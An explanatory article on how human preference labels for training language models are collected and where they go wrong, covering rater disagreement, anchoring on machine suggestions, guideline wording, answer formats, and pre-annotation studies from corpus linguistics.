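# Anchoring and consistency in human preference labels for model outputs

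## What a preference label is and how it can be unreliable

A preference label is a recorded human judgment that one response from a language model is better than another response to the same prompt. Some labels also record how much better it is, and some record a tie. Developers collect labels from raters, who read the responses and choose between them, and use the labels to train models and to compare finished models. The main training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's comparisons of outputs instead of from a written rule for what a good output is.

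Developers use preferences mostly where no program can check the answer. A test can show whether code runs or a sum is right, but not which of two poems is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives students the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. For such questions, the rater's choice is the closest thing anyone has to a correct answer, so developers can easily train on errors in that choice without noticing them.

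### One label from start to finish

Few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. NVIDIA published both in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five raters then judged each pair independently. Each rater chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared that neither response was valid, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. Raters could search the web but not use language-model tools.

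Wang and colleagues then combined the separate choices into one label. They coded the grades from −3 to 3, averaged the three choices closest to each other and rounded the result. Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The closest three are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, so the label is 2, meaning that Response 2 is better. The two raters who preferred Response 1 have no effect on the label. The team dropped pairs whose closest three choices were more than two points apart, and left pairs that averaged to zero out of training. The released dataset contains 40,476 labelled pairs.

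Many projects collect only one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four labels for every pair but samples one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". With only one label per pair, a project can't use other raters' labels to outvote a mistake.

According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the graded choice to a chosen response and a rejected one before training. These labels are then used to train a reward model, which learns to score any response. In the last step, described in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until it tends to produce higher-scoring responses. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they rely on the same labels.

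The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73 times in 100. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction. During training, the penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. A surprising label moves the scores further than an expected one, about 2.7 times as far in this case, which is useful if the surprising label is right.

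The figure of 0.73 can mean more than one thing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) interprets the probability as the preference of a whole population, with each label a random draw from it, and notes that the field has widely and "unconsciously" made this assumption. But the formula doesn't distinguish this case from two others that would produce the same labels: one where each person picks A 73% of the time, and one where an evenly split population has seen a hint in favour of A.

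### What the procedure takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state three assumptions behind the procedure: each person has a preference between the responses, the task captures that preference, and pooling the raters' labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They doubt these assumptions for vaguer and more value-laden judgments. Where one response is clearly better, they think raters probably hold stable preferences and the task probably captures them.

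A rater may not have a preference to report. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a standard offer of help in reply, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. These were scores for single responses, not choices between two, but choices have the same problem because people asked for an answer will give one. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when someone forms it while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that, in preference labeling itself, raters failed to notice that experimenters had swapped their preferences.

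The task may also capture the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each rater may hold a firm preference and report it faithfully, but a developer who pools their answers still gets a mixture of three different measurements.

Pooling labels from several raters can recover the right answer only if there is one. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the developers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide because they represent the public. If the question is whether a response contains a factual error, disagreement means that somebody is wrong, and taking a majority vote is sensible. If the developer wants to know what a varied public finds offensive, a 60–40 split is the finding. Coyne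 argues that agreement between raters is not an appropriate test of quality in that case, and this seems right, because high agreement could simply mean that the developer recruited people who think alike.

### Agreement is not correctness

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, either by another rater or by the same rater later. Validity is the degree to which it measures what the developer set out to measure. Labels that change at random cannot be usefully valid, but even perfectly stable labels can be invalid.

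The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average across all pairs. Some agreement happens by chance, since two people choosing between A and B by coin toss would agree about half the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this.

Suppose three raters, working separately, compare two responses to each of ten factual questions. Response A is always short and correct, while response B is wrong but well laid out and full of invented references. All three raters choose B on nine of the questions, and on the tenth two choose B and one chooses A. Raw pairwise agreement is 93%, but only one of the 30 labels is correct, and the majority vote is wrong on every question.

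*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which human judges, and language models acting as judges, shifted towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. The guidelines also warn that researchers tend to infer validity from reliability because reliability is much easier to measure. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five separate runs of a language model over the same texts agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but this showed only that the model's results were repeatable.

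Filtering can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement for HelpSteer3-Preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, and attribute it partly to the removal of outlying choices and disputed pairs. The figure is a fair description of the labels they kept, but it doesn't estimate how often two raters would agree on a new pair.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

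Raters differ from each other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gave each pair of responses to three to five raters, and for 22% of the pairs, the raters disagreed and the overall preference was zero.

The same rater can also judge the same pair differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but this consistency is low enough to matter.

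A different kind of error arises when every rater sees the same machine suggestion, meaning a label, verdict, critique or analysis that a program produced. Any influence the suggestion has on the raters is in the same direction.

A rater's score for a response pair can be modelled as t + s + d + e, where t is the true value, s is a shift common to all raters, d is this rater's personal leaning and e is random noise in that judgment. If leanings and noise are independent across raters and centred on zero, averaging n raters divides the variance of d + e by n but leaves s unchanged. Averaging n scores from the same rater reduces only e, so both s and d remain.

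Majority votes behave the same way. In the table below, an unaided rater picks the better response 70% of the time, and a wrong suggestion on the screen lowers this to 40%. Both percentages are illustrative.

| Number of raters | Majority correct, no suggestion | Majority correct, wrong suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

Adding raters helps in the middle column but hurts in the right-hand column. If the wrong suggestion influenced raters more strongly, label quality would even appear to improve, because raters would agree more often. Two unaided raters in this example agree on 58% of pairs, but if the wrong suggestion left each of them only a 10% chance of choosing correctly, they would agree on 82%.

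Raters' errors are hard to keep independent, even when no machine is involved. Raters who took the same training course may pick up the same habits. Wang and colleagues noticed that one vendor's raters mostly gave firm verdicts while another vendor's raters clustered near "slightly better", and suggested training and easier prompts as possible causes. If the errors of any two raters correlate at 0.2, the variance of their average error never falls below a fifth of a single rater's error variance, however many raters are added. A rater's own inconsistency may not average out either. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent ones did.

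### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value that the judge has already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce an irrelevant number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

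An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group shown 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while the group shown the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from the result.

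Later research supports the general effect but finds that its size varies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds that high and low anchors separate people's answers by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchors were random numbers, like those on the wheel, and when researchers offered incentives or tried to correct the bias. A preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not weaken the effect, so paying raters for accuracy is not a dependable way to reduce anchoring.

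The original evidence for anchoring concerns numerical estimates, so applying it to preference labels is an extrapolation. A rater choosing between A and B has no scale to adjust along, although a six-point grade comes closer to one. Unlike a random number from a wheel of fortune, a machine suggestion also usually carries some information. A rater who follows a good suggestion may be acting sensibly and may produce a better label. The suggestion does harm when it is wrong and the rater would have been right without it.

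### Where a machine suggestion can enter

Suggestions can reach preference work at several points, and not all of them are visible to the rater.

- The form may arrive with a choice already filled in, which the rater confirms or corrects. The developers of Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, had their latest reward models rank the responses first, as "initial guidance for human annotators", according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). If raters lean towards that ranking, the next reward model learns partly from the opinions of the last one.
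- The form may be empty while the screen displays a program's verdict beside it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed anchoring on language-model suggestions among crowdworkers, in a deliberately ambiguous annotation task that did not involve choosing between responses.
- The rater may read a machine-written critique. A critique that lists three faults in A and none in B favours B without naming a winner. It may equally point out a real error that the rater would have missed.
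- A program may have screened the pairs before any rater saw them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares methods for selecting which pairs to label, though a language model supplies the labels there. For Seed1.5-VL, the developers filtered responses by similarity and length before people ranked them. Screening anchors nobody on a particular answer, but it settles which comparisons people get to make, and pooling more raters cannot restore a pair that the program removed.

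Raters can also seek out suggestions by consulting a chatbot while they work. HelpSteer3-Preference forbade this. By contrast, the guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) contained passages on using language models. The developers removed these passages before giving the guideline to a language model judge.

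## Writing the question and the guidelines

A developer has to decide several things before anyone labels a pair of responses, including whether raters may consult a chatbot. These decisions usually go in the guidelines, the written instructions that raters read before they start. The guidelines centre on the question shown on the screen, which may be as short as "Which response is better?"

### What a guideline has to settle

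Raters need to know what "better" means. One way to define it is to give them a role. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, told raters to imagine that they had sent the query and to think about what they would want from an answer. Another way is to set the same standard for everyone. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, asked raters which of two responses was more correct.

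Raters also need to know which criterion takes priority when two criteria favor different responses. Sun and colleagues put correctness first and let length, fluency, politeness and formatting count only when the responses were otherwise equal. Similarly, the guidelines for PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, always rank a response free of all 19 listed kinds of harm as safer than one that contains any of them.

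The errors raters can catch depend on what they are allowed to look up. Without a source to consult, they can judge only how believable a response sounds. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters skim the document the model had drawn on. Sun and colleagues showed raters the correct answer, because they wanted to audit an automatic scorer, not test whether raters could solve the problems.

Finally, the guideline has to provide for two equal responses. Raters can pick one anyway, declare a tie or reject both.

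If the author leaves one of these matters open, somebody else settles it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle rarely determines how it should be applied, so someone has to make a further judgment in the instructions, the tie-breaking rule, the method of pooling labels or some later step. It isn't possible to tell from the finished label where that judgment was made.

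### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles leaves the choice to the rater. They call this latitude "discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. Their method checks each principle separately against a pair of responses. A principle scores 1 if response B follows it better, −1 if response A does, and 0 if neither clearly does or the principle is irrelevant. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

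- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: every principle scores 0.

When the principles on the list favor the same response (consensus), they determine the rater's choice. When they favor different responses (conflict), the rater has to put one principle above another. When they favor neither response (indifference), the rater may choose either, and nothing on the list can explain the choice.

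Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles. The principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots with public input. The response pairs came from the test portions of two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 pairs). Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. For each principle on its own, GPT-4o favored neither response in more than half of the pairs.

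Adding principles to the list reduces indifference but creates more conflicts. More specific principles conflict less often, but they leave more pairs that no principle covers.

Human labels also went against the consensus in 28.9% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness", which seems too strong. The HH-RLHF raters never saw the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle favouring a response while the other 20 favour neither. And GPT-4o labelled which response each principle favoured, so the figures measure how often people disagreed with one model's reading of principles they didn't have.

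The conflict cases are more informative, because they show which principles tend to win. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight, w, chosen to fit the labels:

P(label sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every time, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the most weight in the human labels. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as one would expect in data collected to reduce harm.

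GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked the principles differently when Buyl and colleagues asked them to choose between the same responses. On HH-RLHF, they mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. The table gives the share of principle pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from the human labels. A ranking unrelated to the human one would average 50%.

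| Model making the choices | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the labels | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model, trained on the labels | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The standard errors are about 3 to 7 points, and newer models have replaced all of these. Still, the reward models matched the raters' priorities fairly well, while the general-purpose models resolved conflicts differently. On HH-RLHF, DeepSeek-V3's order of priorities was no closer to the human order than a random one. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge and keeps the same principles may therefore get different winners in the cases that the principles don't decide.

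### One conflict worked through

In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer, and agrees that the résumé is bad. One response asks whether it is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other asks the user what is wrong with it and offers to help fix it.

According to GPT-4o, "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" favour the response that asks the question, "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" favour the offer of help, and the other 17 principles score 0. The pair is a conflict, and counting principles doesn't resolve it because two favour each response. The human rater and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the question, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

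This label counts as four wins in the tally of conflicts, one for each pair of a winning and a losing principle. But nothing shows that the rater thought about any of those pairs. A simpler explanation is that the rater didn't want a chatbot to help somebody lie to get a job, and none of the 21 principles is about helping a user deceive other people.

A guideline writer could add a line: "Do not reward a response for helping the user deceive someone else." Raters who read the offer as help with the lie should then prefer the question, however unhelpful it is. But the offer is vague, and a rater could reasonably read it as an offer to write an honest résumé. For that rater, the new line doesn't apply and the conflict remains. This illustrates Razeghi's point that someone still has to decide whether a case falls under the rule.

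### Answer formats

The form on which raters answer also shapes the label. The common formats differ in what they let a rater record.

| Format | What the rater records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Whether the rater had a preference at all |
| Choice with ties | A, B or equal, sometimes with "both bad" | How strong the preference was |
| Strength scale | A grade such as "slightly better" or "much better" | Whether two raters mean the same thing by a grade |
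| Separate ratings | A score for each response on its own | Small differences between responses with equal scores |

Guidelines vary most in how they treat ties. CH-Wang and colleagues allowed ties but told raters to use them "very, very rarely", for responses that were truly indistinguishable or equally poor. Four raters labelled the same 100 items under this rule and agreed moderately, with a Fleiss kappa (a chance-corrected statistic for several raters) of 0.47. Sun and colleagues told raters not to force a preference and gave them a separate label for pairs in which both responses were bad or impossible to judge. Across 1,500 comparisons, raters declared a tie in 36.5% and used the "both bad" label in 8.3%.

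Suppose that raters had to pick a winner in the 44.8% of pairs where they saw none, and picked at random. Two raters who agreed on every other pair would then agree on only about 78% of the set. Developers might blame the raters for disagreement that came from making them choose when they had no preference. Ties would be less common in many projects, because Sun and colleagues used questions with known answers, and two correct answers to such a question are often equally good.

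Raters who break ties at random don't bias the labels in any direction, but if they break ties by habit, for instance by choosing the longer response, the labels record the habit as a preference. Projects have two reasons to discourage ties. Raters can use them to avoid hard comparisons, and many projects discard them, so they pay for a label and get no training pair. A developer can allow ties and still discourage laziness by asking for a reason, as HelpSteer3-Preference did for every choice. This may add little time. CH-Wang and colleagues found that a plain comparison of two long responses took 419 seconds, compared with 455 when raters also marked good and bad passages and ticked reasons.

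Developers can also split the question. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters said which response was more helpful and, separately, which was safer, and a companion dataset recorded one overall preference. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank principles. The ranking from the overall preferences was somewhat closer to the helpfulness ranking, with 25.6% of principle pairs reversed, than to the safety ranking, with 32.1% reversed. They suggest that raters who had to give one answer put helpfulness first. The evidence for this is weak because the gap is about as large as its uncertainty, but the comparison is possible only when a dataset has separate answers.

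### The same responses in two formats

Developers mostly collect comparisons because they believe people compare more reliably than they score. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (CoMeDi workshop, 2025). They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part, each with two responses. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. In one task, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. If they chose one, they said whether it was a little or much better. Each rater did both tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order, and two raters covered each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept the instructions general and didn't define quality.

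Direct comparisons were no more reliable than separate scores. Two raters made the same choice (A, B or neither) on 59% of pairs when they compared directly, and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out the choices from the separate scores. But raters contradicted each other outright, one favoring A and the other B, less often in the scores (14%) than in the direct comparisons (19%). After correction for chance, agreement was almost the same for the two formats, with weighted kappas of 0.40 and 0.38.

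The formats often produced different labels, though. A rater's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same rater's scores only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. Their design can't establish this, because no rater did the same task twice. Much of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, since raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices even when the format stayed the same.

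They also found an overlap of only about a quarter between the items that badly split raters in one format and those that did so in the other, which they take as evidence that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. With two raters per item, however, a wide split also depends on which two people rated it. It is safer to conclude that a developer shouldn't assume that comparisons are cleaner than ratings, or that one can replace the other.

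### Experiments on training and wording

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats the way raters choose as something to adjust. Every method that trains on preference labels assumes some rule for how people choose, which the paper calls a preference model. If people use a different rule, the method infers the wrong preferences from their labels. For example, someone comparing two short clips of driving could judge by how far each car got or by how good each driver's decisions were.

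The experiments used tasks made of a sequence of decisions and tested three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen rule. The first gave people the information they needed to apply the rule. This was a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the true reward in advance, which is what the labels are supposed to reveal in real projects. The second trained people to follow the rule. The third changed only the wording of the question. Rewording also moved choices towards the chosen rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for certain rules in certain settings.

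None of these people were judging text. The paper notes that preference labelling for language models usually concerns a single decision, where the differences between such rules largely disappear. A developer who rewords a question should still test whether raters now choose differently, because a wording that works in one setting may have little effect in another.

### Guidelines that prescribe and guidelines that invite

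*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two opposed aims for annotation guidelines. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view for raters to apply, so departing from it is a mistake. A descriptive guideline asks raters for their own views, so differences between them are part of the result. The paper advises dataset builders to choose one aim and state it, because the two kinds of label serve different purposes.

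Most of the guidelines above are clearly either prescriptive or descriptive. Sun and colleagues wrote prescriptive guidelines, with a reference answer and a fixed order of criteria. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately wrote descriptive ones. So did CH-Wang and colleagues, whose form even included "I just disagree with it" among the reasons for disliking a passage, although their rule on ties was a firm instruction. Problems arise when a developer writes a descriptive guideline and then treats annotators in the minority as careless, or writes a prescriptive one and presents the labels as what people like.

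A descriptive guideline still needs clear instructions. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) separate disagreement caused by gaps in the guideline from disagreement caused by ambiguous text. They study language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, someone is halfway to the subway when they decide to walk to work, and raters must judge whether that person woke up early and decided to walk. The answer depends on what time the second sentence refers to, which the guideline can specify. In another example, an organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens. Some raters infer that a waiting list exists and others don't. Jayaweera and Dorr regard this split as a real difference in how people read.

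A strict enough rule, such as "Count only what the text states," would still end the raters' disagreement about the waiting list by imposing one of two reasonable readings on all of them.

### Whether detailed rules buy agreement

The main objection to detailed guidelines is that each rule moves a decision from the rater to the person who wrote the rule. With enough rules, the label no longer reflects the rater's own judgment. If a guideline told raters to choose the longer response, they would agree almost perfectly, and a program that counts characters could replace them. Rules about tone or caution have the same effect, though it is harder to see. The developer gets high agreement, trains a model on the labels and describes it as aligned with human preferences, but the preferences are those of whoever wrote the guidelines. The way raters are selected can have the same effect. Buyl and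 colleagues note that OpenAI once used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for choosing labelers.

A vague question also influences raters, because those who form a preference on the spot may base it on length or layout. Nobody can inspect how "Which response is better?" influenced them, but people can read, criticize and revise a written rule. Buyl and colleagues make a similar argument from law, where judges' discretion is tolerable partly because courts give reasons that others can review. They object that raters currently have wide discretion and leave almost no record of how they used it.

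In Coyne's terms, the reply succeeds when raters stand in for the developer, as on factual accuracy or help with crime, but not when they represent the public, as on humour or how blunt advice should be. Publishing a rule that settles such a question makes it clear that the developer has substituted its own judgment for the public's, but the developer still can't learn from the labels what the public prefers.

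### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose the instruction is "Choose the better response", and it doesn't allow ties or mention looking things up. A user asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord and names the city. Response A is friendly and gives four short steps, but it says the landlord has 60 days to reply when the local rule is 30. Response B gives the right deadline and recommends a tenants' advice service, but it is long and stiff.

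Of five raters, one might choose A because it is easy to act on, and another because it is kind. A third might look up the deadline and choose B, and a fourth might choose B for its referral. The fifth might see no difference and pick A because it is on the left. The majority label would then be A, by three to two, even though A gives the wrong deadline.

A revised instruction could read:

1. Imagine that you sent this message. Choose the response that would help you more with what you asked.
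2. Check any fact that your choice depends on. You may search the web, but do not use a chatbot.
3. If only one response contains an error that could change what the user does, choose the other, however well written the first one is.
4. Otherwise, use your own judgment about tone, length and advice to consult someone else.
5. If you would be equally content with either, mark a tie. If you would not want to receive either, mark "both bad". Give your reason in one sentence.

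If every rater finds the error, the new instruction should produce five votes for B on this pair. It removes the disagreement between the rater who checked and those who didn't, specifies whether accuracy outweighs charm, and means the fifth rater no longer has to invent a preference.

If the deadline in A were corrected, lines 2 and 3 would no longer separate the responses. The raters who value ease and kindness would probably still choose A, while the one who values the referral would choose B. The author should add a rule about referrals only if the developer has a considered view of them. Otherwise, the split is information about what users want. Raters will still sometimes disagree about line 3 as well. For example, if A gave 31 days instead of 30, they could differ over whether the error would change what the user does.

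A developer could test these predictions about how raters would behave by randomly assigning raters to the old or new wording, giving both groups the same pairs, and comparing which responses win and how often raters agree. If agreement rises and the winners stay the same, the revision has probably removed noise. If the winners change, the new wording is measuring something else, and the author needs a better reason to use it than higher agreement.

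## What corpus builders learned from correcting machine output

Once the question is written, a developer has to decide whether raters start from an empty form or from an answer that a program has filled in. Linguists who build corpora (large collections of text with grammatical labels on the words) have run experiments on this choice since at least 1990. They often use pre-annotation, in which a program labels the text first and a person corrects it. The experiments below measured how strongly a machine's proposal influences the human label and how this affects speed, agreement and accuracy, though none of them involved preference labels.

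### From the Brown Corpus to the Penn Treebank

Between 1971 and 1978, researchers at Brown University tagged the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English. A tag is a code for a word's part of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A program called TAGGIT assigned the first tags with about 77% accuracy, according to Garside (1984), and people then proofread its output extensively. Garside was on a team tagging the LOB corpus, a matching collection of British English. The team wanted the computer to do as much as possible, to save manual work and keep the tagging consistent. According to ICAME's *The LOB tagging suite*, the team developed its own program by analysing the finished Brown tags, so TAGGIT's corrected output influenced the new program.

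Some corpora were too large to correct in full. The builders of the British National Corpus corrected only a core of two million words by hand. *A Brief Users' Guide to the Grammatical Tagging* puts the errors left in the corpus at about 1.7% of words.

The builders of the Penn Treebank compared correcting a program's tags with tagging by hand before they adopted correction. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz reported the test in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (1993). The treebank, a corpus that records the structure of each sentence, contained over 4.5 million words of American English by 1992. Four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, practised correcting for 15 hours and tagging by hand for six. Each then tagged four texts of about 2,000 words by hand, and afterwards corrected four other texts that a program called PARTS had already tagged.

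| | Tagging by hand | Correcting PARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Words on which an annotator differed from the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting did better on all three measures. Much of the remaining disagreement came from one scientific text, in which a symbol stood in for chemical formulas. The guidelines didn't say how to tag the symbol, and having a machine's draft evidently didn't make up for the missing rule. Without that text, disagreement in the correcting task fell to 3.5%.

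The speed result is convincing, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990), an earlier and fuller report, shows that the two sets of texts were not equally hard. The raw output of PARTS differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words in the texts that people tagged by hand and 7.8% in the texts that they corrected. (The 1993 article gives the 9.6% but wrongly describes the hand-tagged versions of those texts as corrected.) If the corrected texts were easier for people to the same degree, their error rate would have been about 4.4% when tagging those texts by hand, compared with 4.0% when correcting them, leaving less than a third of the original advantage. The annotators also did all their hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they started correcting.

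The benchmark wasn't independent of the program either. Marcus and colleagues made it by converting the existing Brown tags and correcting the result by hand, and PARTS had been trained on Brown Corpus material. If an error in the Brown tags survived in the benchmark, an annotator who accepted the same error from PARTS would be scored as correct.

The drop in disagreement is also ambiguous, because two people who correct the same draft agree on every word they both leave alone, whether or not its tag is right. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* cites the 7.2% figure as a reason to think that 97%, a common estimate of human agreement on tags, is too high.

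The Penn team also had annotators correct machine output for sentence structure, but without a comparable test. To keep output per hour high, the team didn't require annotators to draw any distinction that the parser (the program that proposes a structure) didn't already draw. The parser therefore influenced which labels existed as well as which ones people chose. As precautions, the team let annotators give a word two tags if they were unsure, and kept the machine's tag beside the human one to help find recurring errors. Marcus and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the tags in the corpus were wrong, but well under 1% in the parts that two people had corrected and the team had then adjudicated.

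Builders of treebanks for German, French and Arabic also started from the output of automatic tools, as Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. The usual justification was the Penn experiment, although it tested only tagging, with one program.

### How good the draft has to be

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, varied the quality of the draft tags by training eight versions of a tagger on between 10 and 37,990 sentences of the Penn Treebank. The taggers' accuracies ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then corrected the output.

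The two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, and about 2.5 minutes each to correct the best tagger's output. Even a much worse tagger saved nearly as much time. Correction was significantly slower only with the 66.5% accurate tagger, and training on just 50 sentences was enough to reach 81.6% accuracy. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time whatever the quality of the draft, while correcting it takes longer the more errors it has, so once errors are few enough, most of the time goes to reading.

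To measure the effect on accuracy, they had both annotators tag 50 sentences by hand and later correct machine-tagged versions of the same sentences. Half of these came from the best tagger and half from the 81.6% tagger. The table gives each annotator's accuracy against the published Penn tags.

| | Best tagger: by hand | Best tagger: corrected | 81.6% tagger: by hand | 81.6% tagger: corrected |
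|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers, but the more accurate one made about 12 extra errors in 523 words with the poor tagger. Fort and Sagot attribute these to lapses in concentration, because the errors were obvious and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without a draft. The more accurate annotator's errors were mostly random when tagging by hand but more systematic with the best tagger. For example, the annotator marked past participles as adjectives, as the tagger itself tended to do, and adding more annotators would not average such errors out.

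These are small samples from two people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a project that measured only annotation time would have rated the two taggers about equal and missed the loss of accuracy.

Sentence structure is harder to label than parts of speech. Several of the studies use dependency parsing, in which every word points to another word, its head, and carries a label for the relation between them. In "She reads books", "She" points to "reads" as its subject, and "books" points to "reads" as its object. The unlabelled attachment score is the percentage of words with the right head, and the labelled attachment score is the percentage with both the right head and the right relation.

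In *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, Skjærholt (2013) timed two trained linguists who were building a Norwegian treebank from newspaper text. They corrected drafts from parsers trained on Danish (labelled score 46.7), Swedish (68.1) or Norwegian (83.5), or from a trivial rule that attached each word to the one before it (3.9), without knowing which they had. Drafts from the Danish parser took half as long to correct as those from the trivial rule, and the Norwegian parser halved the time again, so for this task better drafts kept saving time. Skjærholt also cites work on the Penn Chinese Treebank, where correcting one parser's drafts took 58% of the time needed for unaided annotation, and correcting a better parser's took 50%.

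Both linguists annotated 400 of the sentences. Their labelled agreement was 94.0% on drafts from the Danish parser and 95.3% on drafts from the Norwegian one. Skjærholt points out that higher agreement can mean that the annotators came closer to the correct analysis or that the parser influenced them more. Without an answer key, the experiment couldn't show which had happened. Agreement was highest, at 99.1%, on the trivial drafts, but that figure comes from only ten sentences.

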